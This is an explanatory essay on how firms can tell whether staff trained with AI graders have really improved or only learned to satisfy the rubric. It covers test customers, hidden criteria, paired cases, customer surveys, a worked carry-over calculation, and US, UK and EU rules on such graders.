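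Critics of scripts in banking predict the opposite. Martin (2026), in *The 'shampoo bottle' theory of bank sales training*, a column in American Banker, argues that managers who try to take all the reasoning out of a job will get employees who stop reasoning. This is an opinion about tightly scripted sales conversations, not a finding about AI graders. An AI grader could make the problem worse by checking every call against the script. It could also let a firm loosen the script, if the grader were good enough to recognize a sound explanation in the employee's own words.

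A third view is that software should not be the only teacher. In *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?* (Crosman, 2026), Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, argues that companies need new ways to combine apprenticeship with AI for their newest staff. An experienced colleague who overheard the call about Medicare could ask the trainee why she thought the state was paying that woman's premiums.

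## How to tell compliance from gaming

A firm needs an *audit measure* to tell whether its trainees have become better at serving customers or only at satisfying the AI grader. This is a second measure of the same skill that trainees have not practiced for and gain nothing by gaming. NAEP serves this purpose for American schools. Firms would have to build their own, and every way of doing so costs more than reading a practice score.

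### Test customers

The most direct method is for a firm to have actors pose as customers. An actor phones an insurance agent, says she wants to keep her heart doctor, and notes what the agent tells her. The agent thinks the call is real, and the caller can notice what a transcript leaves out, such as a disclaimer read too fast to follow. Because the firm invented the caller's needs, it knows what good advice would have been. Researchers used this method to catch the Indian insurance agents who switched to products without a disclosure requirement.

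Test calls are expensive because one call is a poor guide to an agent, and a firm needs many to detect a modest change. Suppose scores on test calls have a standard deviation of 20, and the firm wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of 6 points. If it tests different agents before and after the training, the number of calls it needs each time is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 6² ≈ 174

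The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 percent chance of detection. At an assumed $50 a call, the two rounds would cost about $17,400. Many small firms don't have 174 agents to call.

Staff can game test calls by learning to recognize them. Test customers tend to ask tidy questions, have no account history and never buy. Once a team has shared these signs, its agents can follow the rules carefully on calls they suspect are tests and carry on as usual with everyone else. A firm can check for this by asking agents to pick out the test calls from the past month. If they do no better than chance, the calls are still going unrecognized. Sales managers may also warn their teams, so someone else should run the program.

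AI voices could make the calls much more cheaply, but staff who practice with simulated customers might recognize them sooner. Secret AI callers would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's AI Act, which generally requires systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI. These transparency rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

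### Criteria that trainees never practice

A cheaper test uses recordings the firm already has. Suppose the firm writes twelve criteria for a good call but puts only eight in the training rubric. After three months, it scores the same live calls on all twelve. If scores have risen on those eight but not on the other four, trainees have learned little beyond the rubric.

The firm should choose the four hidden criteria at random. Otherwise it will tend to hide the ones it cares about least, and flat scores on those would only show that trainees know what matters. The firm also needs people to check some answers, because software that misreads a denial as a promise will do so on the hidden criteria too. This method can't detect anything missing from the recordings, such as what a customer believed when she hung up.

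Hidden criteria stop working once they leak, which usually happens when a manager mentions one in someone's appraisal. The firm can delay this by reporting only team averages and rotating the criteria. If it draws 8 from a pool of 40 each quarter, anyone who wants to game the test has to learn all 40, and will then know most of what a customer needs to hear.

### Cases where the script does not fit

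Suppose a debt collector phones a debtor and the debtor's sister answers. American law generally forbids the collector to tell her about the debt, so he shouldn't recite the required disclosure, which begins by saying that the caller is trying to collect a debt. A collector who recites it anyway because it has always earned him points would break the law.

Cases like this test judgment, which the other measures mostly miss. They work best in pairs that differ in one fact. For example, the debtor answers one call and her sister answers the other. A collector who always recites the disclosure gets the first call right and the second wrong, so he scores 50 percent if the firm grades each call separately and zero if it gives credit only when both calls in a pair are right.

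Experts have to write the cases and agree on the right answers before anyone takes the test, and people probably have to grade the borderline responses. Each pair also becomes less useful as staff talk about it. In this example that does little harm, because a collector who has heard about the trick will start asking who is on the line, which he should do anyway. It does more harm if trainees learn an accidental feature of the cases. If every unusual caller in the simulator hesitates before the crucial fact, trainees will listen for the hesitation.

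A simulator can run hundreds of these pairs cheaply, but it shows only what trainees can do when they know software is monitoring them. Test customers can present a few of the same cases on ordinary working days.

### What customers say they were told

Real customers are better judges than test customers of whether an explanation worked, because they don't already know what the agent should have said. A day or two after a sale, someone other than the agent phones the client and asks what would happen if she withdrew her money next year. In teach-back, the agent asks the same kind of question during the conversation. Asking it afterwards would catch trainee A.

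Clients forget and mishear, even after a good explanation, so one wrong answer is weak evidence about an agent. A firm needs many answers per agent, and it should compare agents who serve similar clients. Some clients will also be more likely to respond than others. Suppose half of all clients understood the product, and 40 percent of them answer the survey, but only 20 percent of the others do. The survey will then show that 67 percent understood. The firm can still compare this year with last year, as long as the same kinds of people keep answering.

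An agent who knows about the survey can rehearse the answers with her client or pass uncertain clients to a colleague. The firm should therefore choose whom to phone, including people who did not buy. It should also ask about facts instead of satisfaction, because an agent can raise satisfaction with a pleasant voice.

### The same test months later

Repeating any of these tests after six months shows whether better conduct lasts, but if agents still receive AI scores every day, it shows only how they behave while software is scoring them. To find out what agents have learned, the firm has to switch off the feedback for some randomly chosen teams and test them again.

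Staff turnover can make the later result look too good. Suppose ten agents average 50 on the first test, and then three who each scored 30 leave. The other seven would average about 59 on the second test without anyone having improved. The firm should compare only people who took both tests. It should also spread the second round over several weeks without announcing it, because a team that knows the date can hold a refresher course the day before.

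Regulators could run some of these tests better than firms can, because they have no sales to protect and can use the same test customers across a whole market. But if a regulator published each firm's results and fined the lowest scorers, firms would start training for the regulator's test as well.

### What a 15 percent carry-over means

Suppose a firm has introduced an AI grader and measured its staff in two ways. The figures are invented.

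| Measure | Before | After | Standard deviation | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Practice score | 60 | 90 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Score on test-customer calls | 50 | 56 | 20 | 0.3 |

The share of the gain that has carried over is:

(6 / 20) / (30 / 15) = 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15

About 15 percent of the improvement in practice sessions also appears with customers. The other 85 percent is not necessarily gaming, because several other explanations would produce the same figures. Some errors would also make 15 percent an overestimate.

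| If this were true | Share carried over |
|---|---:|
| The figures mean what they seem to | 15% |
| 10 of the 30 practice points came from getting used to the software | 23% |
| Half the variance in test-call scores is noise | 21% |
| The top of the scale hid 10 more points of practice gain | 11% |
| Untrained staff also gained 4 points on test calls | 5% |

Noise increases the standard deviation, which makes a gain look smaller when divided by it. If half the variance came from differences between callers and other chance factors, the standard deviation of agents' real skill would be about 14 instead of 20, and a 6-point gain would be 0.42 standard deviations. Firms are most likely to overlook the last row because it requires a comparison group.

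Chance adds more uncertainty. With 100 test calls before the training and 100 after, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, so the share could be between 1 and 29 percent. With 400 calls each time, the share would be between 8 and 22 percent.

Agents may also have the skill but not use it. A firm can check by telling agents, on some of the test calls, that the caller is an actor. If they score 80 on those calls and 56 on the others, more practice is unlikely to help, and the firm should look at its commissions and call-length targets.

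The total score also may not show where a gain came from. Suppose that the test calls award 20 points for the required disclaimer and 80 for everything else. Before the training, agents earned 12 points for the disclaimer and 38 for the rest. Afterwards they earned 18 and 38. Their disclaimer score rose from 60 to 90 percent of the maximum, as their practice scores did. In that case the training taught the script almost perfectly but taught nothing about explaining the product, so the firm should keep the software for the disclaimer and find another way to teach the rest.

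### Whether trainees should see the rubric

People learn faster when they know what counts as good work, and it is unfair to judge them on standards they have never seen. Trainees who have to guess may guess wrong, like the applicants who played down their intuition because they expected an AI to prefer analysis. Staff who can read the rubric can also find its mistakes. If Trainee B had seen the rubric, she would soon have pointed out that she was losing points for telling a client that a fund was *not* guaranteed.

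Hiding what the software counts mostly just delays the point at which trainees can supply exactly that, because they soon learn the rules by using practice tools. Secrecy also favors trainees with the best-informed colleagues.

A sensible rule is to show trainees everything the firm would be happy for them to copy. The firm should publish the full text of a prescribed disclaimer, because it wants trainees to say those exact words. For explanations, it can publish the standard, such as "the client can say what she would lose by withdrawing early", with examples of good and bad calls, but leave out word counts and lists of matching phrases. It should keep the audit cases secret but tell staff that they exist.

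A firm unsure how much to tell trainees about scoring could show the detailed rules to a random half of them, and only the standards and examples to the others. If the first group does better in practice sessions but no better with test customers, the detail is helping them game the grader. If it does better in both, the firm should show the detail to everyone.

### American and British rules

American prosecutors have a reason to ask for this kind of evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they consider the "adequacy and effectiveness" of a company's compliance program when deciding whether to bring charges, both at the time of the offense and at the time of the decision. This guidance for prosecutors doesn't directly oblige firms to do anything, but its questions on training include whether the company tested what employees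 learned and whether it evaluated the effect on their behavior. A firm could answer only the first question with a chart of practice scores.

*Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update* (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024) reports that the DOJ's guidance now also covers risks from AI. *Is Your Compliance Program Up to Date?* (Brower, 2026) adds that prosecutors assess whether a company has learned from misconduct elsewhere in its industry. A seller that knew about other firms' misleading calls would therefore have a weak excuse for never checking its own.

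FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokerage firms to supervise their staff through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. Rule 3120 requires firms to test their supervisory procedures and report to senior management at least once a year. Because the standard is reasonableness, neither one bad call nor a high training average is enough to show whether a firm's supervision was adequate. Neither rule prescribes test customers or particular software, but a firm that relies on an AI grader for supervision has to test whether that supervision works, and the grader's own scores are poor evidence of that.

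Britain's Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023, comes closest to requiring a check on what customers understood. Firms must communicate in ways that retail customers are likely to understand and that equip them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, they must test communications before using them and monitor their effect afterwards. Testing is clearly appropriate for a script that a thousand agents will read aloud.

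In one-to-one conversations, staff must also ask, where appropriate, whether the customer understands and has any questions. As with police warnings, a "yes" is weak evidence of understanding. A British firm whose grader rewards staff only for asking would therefore meet one requirement but might miss the purpose of the rules.

### What the EU AI Act says about grading people

The AI Act regulates the grader itself. It bans a few uses of AI and classes others as *high-risk*, meaning they are legal but subject to requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk uses include evaluating learning outcomes in education and vocational training, and monitoring and evaluating people's performance at work.

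The Commission published draft guidance on this list on May 19, 2026, according to its page *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The final version was due by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, and the draft is not binding. Applied to AI-graded training, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would give roughly these results.

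| Use of the software | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Voluntary practice, with feedback only to the trainee | Not high-risk |
| Practice scores that feed into appraisals, promotion or keeping the job | High-risk |
| Grades that count towards a training college's final result | High-risk |
| Checking calls only to meet a legal duty | Not high-risk, unless the firm also uses the results to manage staff |
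| Inferring a trainee's emotions from her voice | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring a customer's emotions from his voice | High-risk |

Whether a practice tool is high-risk therefore depends less on the software than on who sees the score and how they use it. The Commission distinguishes *formative* evaluation, which helps people improve, from *summative* evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, and regards only the second as high-risk in education. This is close to Neal's advice to use separate tests for separate purposes. A firm could get honest practice and a light legal burden by keeping practice scores away from managers.

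A system that uses one rubric for practice and live calls, and sends people back to training when their live scores fall, would be covered by the EU rules. A manager's signature would not change this, because the European Commission counts a decision as the system's if a person formally takes it but relies significantly on the software's output. The exemption for legal duties covers only systems that employers use exclusively to meet those duties, so a bank that checks recorded calls because a regulator requires it would lose the exemption if it added the results to staff appraisals.

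The ban on inferring emotions at work limits how firms can grade tone. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a voice or a face. Software may detect a raised voice, but may not infer from it that an employee is angry. By the same reasoning, a practice tool may report that a trainee spoke at 190 words a minute, but not that she sounded nervous. Software that detects empathy in a written transcript probably falls outside the ban, because text alone is not biometric data.

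The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk rules for employment and education were due to follow on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. The EU published the amending regulation in its Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that it took effect on July 27.

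Some graders will be exempt for longer. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already on the market by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include software for police forces, must comply by August 2, 2030 whether or not their design changes. Vendors update language-model graders often, so disputes about what counts as a significant change seem likely.

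Once the high-risk rules apply, employers will have to tell workers before using such a system on them. Someone seriously affected by a decision will generally be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's part in it and the main reasons for it. This is another argument for using hidden criteria only to judge the training, not individuals. A firm that dismissed an agent for failing hidden criteria would have to reveal them to explain its decision.
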